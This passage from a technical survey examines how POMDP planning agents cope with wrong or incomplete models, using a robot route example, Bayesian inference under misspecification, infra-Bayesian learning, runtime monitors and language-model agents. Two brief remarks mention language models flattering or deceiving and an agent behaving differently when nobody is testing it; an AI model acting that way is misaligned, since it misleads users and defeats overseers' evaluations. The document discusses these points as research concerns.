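One of the mild assumptions concerns the actions. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024), a survey, lists total variation convergence for each fixed action among the conditions that do not guarantee robustness. Suppose an agent can choose any throttle setting between 0 and 1, and the $n$th version of its model is wrong only about the setting $1/n$, for which it predicts an excellent result. The model is eventually right about any particular setting, but the planner always picks the one that the current version gets wrong. This can't go on forever with a finite list of actions, because the model eventually becomes accurate for all of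 them at once.

These results show that the loss disappears, but mostly not how fast. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, supply explicit bounds when the transition and sensor models are both wrong. They first bound $\Delta$, the distance between the ways beliefs move in the true and assumed models, by a constant times the sum of the two total variation errors. The loss is then at most

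$$\frac{2\gamma L\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the best achievable value can change with the belief state. If a similar limit $\hat L$ holds in the assumed model, they improve this to

$$\frac{\gamma\,(L+\hat L)\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as a horizon. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 extends it from 20 steps to 100. With the other constants fixed, this multiplies the first bound by about 26 and the second by about 5.

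Both formulas assume that the agent plans with the wrong model but updates its beliefs with the true one. In practice, it usually has only the wrong model. For this case, Demirci and colleagues add a term that sums the discounted distance between the agent's belief and the correct belief over the whole run. The size of this term depends on whether errors in the agent's belief persist.

### When an agent forgets a wrong belief

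Control theorists call the belief update a *filter*. The filter is stable if two agents that start with different priors, but see the same observations and use the same correct model, eventually hold the same beliefs. For this to happen, the wrong prior must give positive probability to everything the true prior allows. If an agent starts with a zero probability of wind, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero after any number of "windy" reports.

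There are two ways to forget a wrong prior. One is for the hidden state to keep changing, so that its starting value stops mattering. The survey by Kara and Yüksel gives a theorem of this kind. Let $\delta_T$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and $\delta_O$ the smallest overlap between the observation distributions in any two states. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcome in common. At each step, the expected distance between the two agents' beliefs is multiplied by at most

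$$(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O).$$

Suppose the weather changes with probability 0.2 at each step, so that $\delta_T=0.4$, and the robot tests repeatedly. With a test accuracy of 0.70, $\delta_O=0.6$ and the factor is 0.84, which halves the distance every four steps. With an accuracy of 0.85, $\delta_O=0.3$ and the factor is 1.02, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Oddly, the better sensor gives a weaker result, because the guarantee comes from the changing weather and must cover cases where an informative reading temporarily widens the gap between two beliefs.

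If the environment is fixed, as in the product construction, then $\delta_T=0$ and the factor is never below 1. Demirci and colleagues' explicit formula for $L$ has a similar restriction. It requires $\gamma K<1$, where one can take $K=(1-\delta_T)(3-2\delta_O)$. For fixed weather and a test accuracy of 0.85, $K=2.4$, so the formula applies only when $\gamma$ is below 0.42. An agent with such a discount factor gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead. So neither result is much use for a hidden environment that stays the same for a whole run, but the bound of $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$ still holds there.

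An agent can also forget its prior through informative observations. The survey gives a simple condition for this in finite models, using a matrix in which each row lists the observation probabilities for one hidden state. If no row is a weighted combination of the others, the system is observable and the effect of the prior on the agent's predictions disappears. The weather test meets this condition at any accuracy except 50%. Suppose one robot starts with a wind probability of 0.1 and another with 0.3. Once they have seen four more "calm" reports than "windy" ones, their probabilities are about 0.0001 and 0.0004, so their disagreement hardly matters.

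But this takes several tests, and the original robot may run only one. After a single "calm" report, the two robots' probabilities of wind are 0.019 and 0.070.

Small errors can even grow. In an example from the work on incorrect priors, an object's position doubles at every step and the sensor produces pure noise. An object that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but one that starts 0.001 to either side is more than 1 unit away after ten steps. An agent that wrongly assumed the object started at 0 would still believe it was there.

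More observations also don't correct a wrong sensor model. If the test is 70% accurate but the robot assumes 85%, then after three "calm" reports it puts the probability of wind at 0.06%, when the true figure is 0.87%. The robot will usually identify the weather in the end, but it becomes confident too early and may stop testing too soon.

### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* measures how much sensor error a finite-state controller can tolerate. It allows every observation probability to be wrong by up to $\delta$ and finds the largest $\delta$ for which the controller's loss stays acceptable.

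In the route example, with the prior at 0.1, the worst error of size $\delta$ lowers the test's accuracy by $\delta$ in both kinds of weather, and the test policy then earns $6.93-9.8\delta$. The policy can tolerate errors up to $\delta=0.035$ if the acceptable loss is 5%, and up to $\delta=0.14$ if it is 20%. If the accuracy fell to 0.70, the loss would be slightly more than 20%.

For larger problems, an algorithm called Robust Interval Search does the same. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 for $\delta$ and repeatedly halves it. For each trial $\delta$, it computes the controller's lowest value over all the allowed observation functions. Halving works because a larger $\delta$ allows more observation functions, so the lowest value cannot rise as $\delta$ increases.

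If the errors are fixed for the whole run, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the lowest value unless P = NP. If the errors may depend on the history, it is enough to let them vary with the controller's current node, and the lowest value can be computed in polynomial time. The tolerance found for history-dependent errors is also safe for fixed errors.

The table shows the tolerances for history-dependent errors on three standard problems. Tiger is the two-door problem. In Baby, the agent decides when to feed a crying baby, and in RockSample it searches for valuable rocks, here on a 5-by-5 grid.

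| Problem | Tolerance for a 5% loss | Tolerance for a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 |
| RockSample | 0.1413 | 0.7063 |

In Tiger, lowering the listening accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.847 is enough to lose 5% of the value, presumably because opening the wrong door carries such a large penalty. In RockSample, the loss never exceeds 35%, however wrong the sensor model is.

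One case study closely resembles the route example. A rover uses noisy measurements of the sand's grain size and texture to choose between a short corridor that may contain impassable sand and a longer route that is always clear. If a 20% loss is acceptable, the rover can tolerate errors of up to 0.2 in the observation probabilities. In a simplified version with an acceptable loss of 10%, the tolerance is 0.1078 for fixed errors and 0.1006 for errors that depend on the history.

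The difference arises because sand is passable if it is large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose the sand is large and angular. If the rover judges the size correctly but misreads the texture as smooth, it drives into the sand. If it misjudges the size as well, the two mistakes cancel and it takes the safe route. Only a history-dependent error, not a fixed one, can do harm in both cases.

Another case study compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90%. Each passes roughly one faulty part in a hundred when its machine works as specified. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error, so two policies with the same computed performance can differ greatly in robustness.

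The version for history-dependent errors analysed an 8-by-8 RockSample problem, with a chain of 1.5 million states, in about 31 minutes. The version for fixed errors took about three and a half hours on a 7-by-7 grid and ran out of memory on a six-step Tiger problem. Both versions assume that the transition probabilities are right and that an observation with probability zero in the model is impossible in reality. Shields also depend on the second assumption, but they don't need the positive probabilities to be right.

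### Measuring the errors before deployment

An engineer can estimate the prior by counting windy days. If 10 of 100 independent days are windy, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of wind is about 0.05 to 0.18. Over that interval, the test policy's average value ranges from about 6.0 to 7.5, if the test accuracy is right.

The engineer needs to test the sensor in weather identified by another instrument and count the results for calm and wind separately. A single accuracy figure would come mostly from calm days and could hide a high rate of missed wind, and that miss rate determines the worst-case value. If the sensor misses wind in 15 of 100 windy trials, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 24%, and the policy's value in wind could be anywhere from −0.8 to −7.4.

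The tolerance from Robust Interval Search determines how many trials are needed to estimate the sensor's accuracy. In the route example, estimating an accuracy of about 0.85 to within the tolerance of 0.035, with 95% confidence, takes about 390 trials in each kind of weather. In Tiger, where the tolerance is 0.0031, it would take about 51,000 trials for each position of the tiger. If that many trials are impractical, a policy that relies less on the sensor may be better.

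For transitions, the engineer can repeat each action from known states and count the outcomes, as in the interval method for sampled environments. When motion is continuous, it is more natural to measure how far the robot ends up from its predicted position, in centimetres. Demirci and colleagues show that this is sufficient if the sensor's reading probabilities change at a limited rate as the state changes, because their bounds then hold with the Wasserstein distance between transition models in place of total variation. This result also covers models that round positions to a grid. Demirci and colleagues give a counterexample to the same replacement for sensor models, so an engineer still has to measure sensor errors as differences in probability.

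A trial period can reveal an error without identifying its source. The original model predicts that 22% of weather reports will be "windy". The figure would be 36% if the probability of wind were really 0.3, and 34% if the test were really only 70% accurate. An engineer who saw about 35% would know that the model was wrong, but not whether to correct the prior or the sensor model.

Testing twice on each trial day helps separate the two explanations. If the errors are independent and equally likely in calm and wind, the two reports differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, whatever the probability of wind. This is 25.5% at an accuracy of 0.85 and 42% at 0.70. But the jamming sensor described earlier would give two different reports less often, so this method would overestimate its accuracy.

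## Environments missing from the model and environments that respond to the agent

Wrong probabilities leave the robot with the right list of environments: the weather is calm or windy. Now suppose that the ground freezes on a still morning. The short route earns −40 on ice, as it does in wind, and the long route still earns 4. The weather test responds only to moving air, so on ice it reports "calm" with probability 0.9. The policy that tests once and takes the short route after a "calm" report then earns

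$$-1+0.9\times(-40)+0.1\times4=-36.6$$

on average.

| Policy | Calm | Windy | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Short route | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| Test once, then short route only if "calm" | 8.1 | −3.6 | −36.6 |
| Test until one report leads by two | 7.13 | −0.01 | −41.90 |

The last row is the five-node controller from earlier. A verifier would correctly compute its worst-case value over calm and windy weather as −0.01, yet it loses 41.90 on ice. Its extra tests help in wind, but on ice they incur a larger testing penalty and lead the robot onto the short route 99% of the time instead of 90%. The long route does well on ice only because its reward happens not to depend on the ground. The worst-case calculation covered only calm and windy weather, so it did not ensure that any route would do well on ice.

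How much harm it does to omit an environment depends on which cases one averages over. If 1% of days are icy, leaving ice out is a small error in the prior, which lowers the test-once policy's average by about 0.44. Results on wrong priors cover this case. For example, *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the loss for a common Bayesian method at order $H^2\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the true and assumed priors. But a robot at a frozen site is on ice every day, so the distance is 1 and the bound is too loose to rule out any possible loss.

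*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a system that gives language models a POMDP belief state. It makes the same distinction between an uncertain model and an outright misspecified one, and states that under misspecification "none of the guarantees survive".

### What a Bayesian agent believes on ice

Bayes' rule only rescales the prior probabilities, so an environment missing from the model, which has a prior of zero, stays at zero whatever the robot observes. The probabilities of the listed environments must still add up to 1, so evidence against wind counts as evidence for calm. On ice, which the model omits, three tests in a row come back "calm" 73% of the time. The robot is then 99.94% sure of calm, as it would be after three such results in any weather.

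Let $q(o)$ be the true probability of report $o$, and $p_i(o)$ its probability in listed environment $i$. If the reports are independent, the belief state eventually concentrates on the environment with the smallest KL divergence from the truth,

$$D(q\,\|\,p_i)=\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{p_i(o)}.$$

According to *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024), Berk proved this in 1966. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives conditions under which it also holds for much larger models. On ice, the divergence is 0.011 for calm and 1.40 for windy, so the robot becomes certain that the weather is calm. It does so faster than it would on a calm day, because over a long series of tests the odds in favour of calm grow by a factor of about 4.0 per test on ice, compared with 3.4 in calm weather.

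More data therefore don't help, whereas the influence of a wrong prior fades as the sample grows (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

The KL divergence measures how well an environment predicts the observations and ignores the rewards, so the best action in the closest environment can be terrible in the true one. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give a similar example in which Bayesian updating fits a bell curve to data. The curve eventually has the right mean and standard deviation, whatever the true distribution is, but it can understate the probability of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of up to 14 million. They concede that anyone would notice such an extreme mismatch. But disasters happen in the tails, and somewhat fatter tails are harder to notice when the middle of the distribution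 looks like a bell curve.

If the robot observes its reward of −40, it concludes that the weather is windy, because that reward is impossible on the short route in calm weather. This conclusion is false, but if the robot also assumes that the weather will last, it will take the long route from then on, which is the right choice on ice. If it assumes that each day's weather is drawn independently, it will make the same mistake the next morning.

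### When a small error produces a very wrong belief

Suppose the wind sensor has failed and gives each report half the time. The robot can still become nearly certain that it is calm or that it is windy, even though both explain the data equally badly. After 100 tests, one report leads the other by at least ten about 37% of the time by chance, and with an even prior, a lead of ten gives odds of 34 million to one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes this effect with a fair coin and a model that allows only coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads.

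A partial fault can make the robot settle permanently on the wrong answer. If the display sticks on "calm" for a randomly chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of readings, the robot sees "calm" in wind with probability $0.15+0.85\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.41, this probability is less than one half and the robot eventually identifies the wind. Above that value, calm fits the readings better than wind does, and the robot becomes certain that the air is calm. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) finds such a threshold for an agent that learns from an expert's results and wrongly assumes the expert always acts optimally. Past the threshold, the agent becomes confident in a wrong answer and its losses grow linearly with time.

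Bayesian inference can go wrong even when the model contains the right answer. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0) and the rest scatter randomly around a flat line. The model contains polynomials up to degree 50, including the flat line, but it assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. After 100 points, Bayesian updating still favours wiggly curves. A mixture of many curves can imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single curve can do, so bad curves keep their probability because they are useful in the mixture. In a related experiment, over the first 100 points, the prediction error was about three times the minimum.

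Their remedy weakens the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate. A rate of about 0.4 was enough to fix the polynomial example. The remedy would help little on ice, because even with a learning rate of 0.5, three "calm" reports leave the probability of wind at 0.8% instead of 0.06%, still far below the 12% at which the long route becomes better. Their method also chooses a low rate only when the belief remains spread over several hypotheses, but on ice the belief concentrates almost at once.

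Bervoets and colleagues slow the updating in another way, by moving the agent only a fraction of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one at each step. That fraction shrinks over time, for example as $1/n$. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to those of the best *mixture* of the listed environments. With the failed sensor, the best mixture is half calm and half windy, so the robot assigns a 50% probability to wind and sensibly takes the long route. The method again fails on ice, because mixtures of calm and windy predict "calm" with probability between 0.15 and 0.85, and the closest of these to 0.9 is pure calm.

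The most extreme results concern continuous observations. Owhadi and colleagues prove that two analysts with almost identical models and the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In their example, the only data point is 0.5, known to finite precision. The second analyst's model differs from the first analyst's by making values very close to 0.5 a billion times less likely unless a parameter is at least 0.999. This barely changes the model as a whole but moves the estimated mean from 0.5 to nearly 1.

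An obvious objection is that someone has to design this change after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst cases in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depend on the data. The theorem shows that a model's closeness to the truth guarantees nothing by itself, but it doesn't show that ordinary analyses usually go wrong. Owhadi and colleagues also state that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. That applies to the weather test, which has two outcomes, but a depth sensor's readings are close to continuous.

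Small errors can also matter with few outcomes if the model treats weak evidence as conclusive. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), agents choose in turn after seeing a display of some of the earlier choices. The display occasionally omits a choice of option 1, but later agents take every omission as proof that the agent chose option 0. However small this error in their model is, in some cases it prevents them from ever reliably learning the truth. The shield that assumed the weather test never misses wind had the same weakness.

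Belief updating behaves predictably under some conditions. Berk's theorem applies when the list of environments is finite, the observations are independent and a single environment on the list is closest to the real one. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives conditions for convergence when every hypothesis is wrong and the observations depend on one another, as a moving robot's do. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that larger models need stronger assumptions than they would if they contained the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen state that convergence is as fast as in a correct model only if the model also contains every mixture of its hypotheses, but a list such as "calm or windy" does not contain those mixtures.

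None of these conditions ensures a good decision. The environment that best predicts the observations must also rank the policies correctly, or nearly so. For agents that learn from recorded data, *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss in reward by the expected KL divergence between the learned model and the true dynamics. Under standard conditions, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. If no setting of the model's parameters matches the true dynamics, the divergence can't fall below some positive minimum, and the bound stops improving there.

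### When the agent's actions shape its evidence

An agent chooses some of its own data, so the closest environment can depend on its policy. Let $\pi(a)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$. Its long-run belief then favours the environments that minimise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,D\big(q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p_i(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

If $\pi$ is also the best policy under the resulting belief, the agent has no reason to change either. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium, after *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). Anderson, Duanmu and Ghosh (2022) prove in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* that such equilibria exist in a broad class of MDPs with continuous states and actions. A wrong belief can therefore be stable even if the agent calculates correctly.

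The agent's belief may also never settle. Suppose a fleet of robots shares one policy and sees camera reports from the short route every day. The route jams whenever the whole fleet uses it, but the robots' model assumes that it is either usually clear or usually jammed. When the robots believe it is usually clear, they all take it, see a jam and gradually come to believe it is usually jammed. They then switch to the long route, see that the short one is clear and switch back. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) discusses this kind of belief cycling and a spiral in which an overconfident agent's actions generate data that reinforce its error.

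*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method for finding every behaviour that such an agent could persist in. The method starts with all the actions and repeatedly removes any that is not the best response to any belief the remaining actions could produce, until no more can be removed. In the fleet example both routes survive, because taking each one produces the evidence for taking the other. Xu and colleagues propose that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if every surviving action is safe. They apply the idea to flattery and deception by language models. The test still requires knowing how the environment truly responds to each action, which is unknown in an unverified environment.

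### Which responses hidden state can represent

A modeller who understood the jams could add them to the state. Transitions in a POMDP can depend on actions in any way, so a POMDP can in principle model an environment that responds to what the agent has *done*, provided that a finite state can summarise the relevant past. For example, if ice gets smoother each time a robot crosses it, the state only needs to include a count of crossings, up to some limit. Some environments depend on the entire history, which no finite state can summarise. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* proves that an agent can still learn to do well in the long run under a condition called value-stability, which roughly requires that past mistakes don't permanently lower the reward the agent can get.

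The hidden state can also include another agent's strategy and memory, if the strategy is on a known list and the memory is finite. This is harder when both agents learn. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor every day, and each assumes that the other gives way with some fixed probability. Both adjust to what they see, so neither behaves as the other's model assumes. Enlarging each robot's list of possible strategies may not help, because a strategy that does well against everything on a list may not be on it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call this the grain of truth problem and say that finding a general, natural list that avoids it is still an open problem.

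Other environments respond to the policy itself, including to actions it would take but hasn't taken. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, and an opponent who has read its program blocks the one it is more likely to take. The robot never gets through if it always picks the same corridor, but gets through half the time if it tosses a fair coin. No single POMDP can reproduce this, because in a POMDP the value of tossing a coin between two policies is the average of their values, which here would be zero.

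A multi-environment POMDP can represent this opponent, with one environment for each blocked corridor, and worst-case planning then chooses the coin. This works because the opponent is hostile, but worst-case planning can choose badly when the agent faces a predictor that is not hostile.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box contains \$1. An opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent that takes only the opaque box earns \$9 on average, and one that takes both earns \$2.

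If a modeller treats the contents of the opaque box as a hidden state fixed before the agent acts, taking both boxes is worth \$1 more whatever that box contains, so average-case and worst-case planning both recommend it. The modeller can fix this example by letting the action determine the probability of a full box, even though the prediction came first. This fix doesn't work when the environment's response depends on the policy's probabilities in more complicated ways, as with the two corridors.

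Environments can respond to agents outside puzzles too. For example, drivers may behave differently around a self-driving car once they know how cautious it is. Aryal and colleagues report that Bell and others showed in 2021 that standard learning agents in these environments can settle only on policies that are best given the environment's response to them, and that these policies may not earn the most reward.

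### Adding a catch-all environment

A modeller who suspects that the list of environments is incomplete can add one called "something else" and give it a positive prior probability. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) shows that moving an arbitrarily small amount of prior probability onto the true environment that was omitted can be enough for the belief to converge to it. It also shows that the conclusions are fragile, since two almost identical priors can lead to beliefs that stay apart forever.

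However, "something else" needs observation probabilities and rewards of its own. Suppose it has a prior probability of 5% and assigns each weather report a probability of 50%. After three "calm" reports on ice, its probability falls to 1.2%, because those reports are more likely under calm. A more flexible version treats the unknown frequency of "calm" reports as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It would eventually become more probable than calm, but it would typically take more than 500 tests to become even as probable, and each test reduces the agent's reward by 1.

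Adding ice to the model doesn't make it visible to this sensor. With a 5% prior on ice and the correct reporting probability of 0.9, it would still take about 260 tests for ice to become as likely as calm. Ice can affect the decision much earlier through its prior, because the planner now accounts for the −40. If the prior on ice is above about 9%, the long route is better even after a "calm" report. A modeller who chose a prior that high would have the robot take the long route every day and lose 2.93 per trip if there is never any ice.

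### Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

A modeller can leave parts of the description of an unknown environment open. For example, one hypothesis could be that the long route earns 4 and the short route earns anything from −40 to 10. This hypothesis is true on ice, although the modeller may never have thought of ice. An agent that maximises its guaranteed reward takes the long route and earns 4.

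*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, builds a theory of learning on this idea. In its simpler versions, a hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set $\Psi$ of probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent values a reward function $f$ at its worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that has several such hypotheses and must learn which are true. In each round, the outcome may come from any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the choice of distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its reward falls short of what the best action under the true hypothesis would guarantee. If several hypotheses are true, the agent eventually gets at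 least about as much reward as the highest of their guarantees.

For example, suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the short route earns at least 9 on average after a "calm" report. This is true in the original model, so the agent would learn to use the short route. On ice the hypothesis is false, and the agent would learn to fall back on the guaranteed 4, but only by trying the short route and losing 40 each time. A bound on total regret doesn't prevent these early losses, which matter more than the long-run average when one mistake is irreversible.

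In robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore tends to zero. With 20 states, 4 actions and rewards of at most 1 per step, though, the bound is no better than the trivial one until there have been at least $20^3\times4=32{,}000$ episodes. This result also assumes that the agent sees the state, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

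Kosoy and Pathak address the computational problem for one-step decisions. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that represents the average outcomes it considers possible. It repeats the action with the best worst-case score, where outcomes outside the ellipsoid count for less. When the observed average moves too far outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with $\log T$. The learner runs in polynomial time and its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate. (They had a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved.)

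This works when the sets of actions and outcomes are both balls and the hypotheses are linear constraints. If the outcomes form a simplex instead, the problem becomes NP-hard. This is a limitation for POMDPs, because the probability distributions over a finite set of observations form a simplex. When there are few actions, a standard algorithm for adversarial problems is still efficient.

Aryal and colleagues have built a small working agent. It represents each possibility by a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and values a reward function $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their expected reward to $b$ instead of discarding it. This keeps later choices consistent with the original plan, because the worst possibility can depend on what the agent would have earned under a different observation.

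In the main test, one of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it plays the 70% machine. The Bayesian agent in the table always chooses the machine with the higher expected reward.

| World | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky 99% of the time | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Risky 99% of the time | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.040 | 9.6 |
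| Risky 99% of the time | Bayesian, expects risk 1% of the time | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| Risky 1% of the time | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| Risky 1% of the time | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids most catastrophes without a prior on risk, but in a mostly safe world its median regret is about a hundred times higher. This test doesn't involve a missing environment, because both agents have the risky world on their lists. The Bayesian agent does badly because it gives that world too little weight. In a test based on Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, but it has nothing to learn because the experimenters gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy.

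Sets of probabilities relax the requirement that one hypothesis be exactly right, but some hypothesis must still be true. If the long route crosses a bridge that closes on icy days, the guarantee of 4 is also false.

### Monitors that detect improbable observations

The runtime monitor described earlier checks for transitions that the model rules out. A POMDP often gives every observation a nonzero probability, so a monitor may have to look for improbable observations instead. It can compute how likely the recent observations are in each listed environment and switch to a fallback policy if they are too unlikely in all of them.

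On ice, such a monitor would detect nothing unusual in the weather reports. Three "calm" reports are the most likely result in calm weather, with a probability of 0.61. An engineer could set the monitor to detect an excess of "calm" reports (90% instead of 85%), but it would need about 590 tests on the same icy morning to do so nine times out of ten with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Owhadi and colleagues similarly say of models in general that gross misspecification can be detectable before a full Bayesian analysis, but that one usually can't be sure the model is right.

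The monitor would do much better if it also watched the result of the trip. After three "calm" reports, the model assigns a probability of 0.0006 to a loss of 40 on the short route, so a single icy trip would set off the alarm. By then the robot has lost 43, counting the tests. The alarm can protect later trips, and other robots if they share the information. To protect the first trip, the robot needs to measure something that differs on ice, such as the ground temperature or how much the wheels slip in the first metre, before it commits to the route.

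A monitor that checks more measurements raises more false alarms. If it checks 20 independent measurements before each trip, and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, it raises a false alarm before 18% of trips on ordinary days. If each alarm sends the robot along the long route without a test, the false alarms add an average loss of about 0.53 per trip. If the monitor always detects ice, it prevents a loss of 40.6 on each icy day, so the monitor is worthwhile when at least about 1.3% of days are icy. An engineer who hasn't thought of ice can't make this calculation, and has to choose the measurements and alarm thresholds without it.

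The fallback must also work in the environment that set off the alarm. The long route is a good fallback here because it earns 4 on ice. If a drone meets unexpected wind, landing immediately might be safe over a field but disastrous over a motorway.

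## Language-model agents in open environments

A modeller who learns about ice can add it to the robot's model, but it is much harder to say what a complete model would contain for an agent that works through software, the web and other people. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads text, such as a request or a search result, and chooses the next action, such as running a command or sending an email. Much of what matters to its choices is hidden, including what a database contains, whether a web page is accurate and what the user really wants, so researchers often describe its task as a POMDP.

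### A POMDP without probabilities

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical description of a language-model agent in a partially observable environment. The hidden states are things such as database contents and user preferences. The actions are the agent's replies and tool calls, and the observations are users' messages and the tools' output. The description names a transition function and a reward function but includes no observation function, list of states or probabilities. The history of actions and observations "serves as the belief state", and each transition just adds the latest action and observation to the end of the text.

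A policy loses nothing by depending on the history, which contains everything the agent has observed. But computing a belief state from the history requires transition and observation probabilities. Without a prior and the accuracy of the test, the reports "calm, calm, windy" are compatible with almost any probability of wind. These probabilities are hard to estimate from records of past runs, because a long text history hardly ever occurs twice, which leaves almost no repeated cases to count.

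Abichandani and colleagues measure how consistently an agent behaves, and they don't need these numbers to do it. They run the agent twice from the same history and score each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Training agents to lower the expected total made their progress on tasks less variable in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and improved final progress in all eight. But consistency is independent of correctness, as they point out, and an agent that makes the same mistake in every run is perfectly consistent.

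For robustness guarantees, the missing numbers matter a great deal:

| Guarantee | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Average-case or worst-case value | Transition and observation probabilities for every candidate environment |
| Certificate for an extracted controller | The same probabilities and a finite set of observations |
| Shield | A list of every possible transition and observation |
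| Violation risk from a sample | Independent environments from the deployment distribution |

Only the last of these doesn't require a model of the hidden states. By the earlier calculation, if an agent succeeds at 459 independently drawn tasks, we can be 99% confident that its failure rate on new tasks from the same source is at most 1%, however the agent works internally. This limit may not hold in actual use, because users, websites and software keep changing and the agent may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

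*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of 120 papers, in which POMDPs seldom appear. Classical methods get their guarantees by assuming a model of the environment, but language-model agents generally have no explicit model. Lin and colleagues add that such an agent may also be unsure whether its own reasoning is correct. The standard theory does not account for this uncertainty, because it assumes that Bayes' rule is applied without mistakes.

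A guarantee for these agents might still take the form proposed in *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026; not the Majumdar of *PAC-Bayes Control*). The agent chooses among $M$ tools, of which only $k$ matter for its tasks. After $T$ steps of data, its value falls short of the optimum by an amount of order $k\sqrt{\log M/T}$, so going from 10,000 tools to a million raises the shortfall by only about 22%. Partial observability adds a loss proportional to the error in the agent's representation of the belief state. The quality of the language model would affect the guarantee through this error, but measuring the error would require knowing the correct belief state.

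### Beliefs in words

Some researchers have tried to give language-model agents something closer to a real belief state. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to maintain the belief and another to act on it. After each observation, the belief model rewrites a list of short claims about the environment and labels each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The acting model receives the goal, the list and the latest observation but not the history, so the length of its input stays nearly constant however long the task is.

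Reinforcement learning trains both models in text adventure games. The acting model earns a reward of 1 for completing the game. The belief model earns rewards for updating its claims logically, for matching the true state of the game, for using a variety of labels and for eventual success. Another language model judges the logic and the match with the true state.

Singh and colleagues trained the agent only on a game called Quest, with at most 15 turns, and tested it on three games with up to 100 turns. The table gives the percentage of games completed with Qwen3-4B, the larger of their two base models. The comparison agent used the same success reward to learn which actions to choose, but kept no explicit belief.

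| Game | Untrained model | Trained without a belief | Agent-BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | 61.5 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Treasure | 65.0 | 72.5 | 81.0 |
| Cooking | 69.5 | 75.5 | 69.0 |
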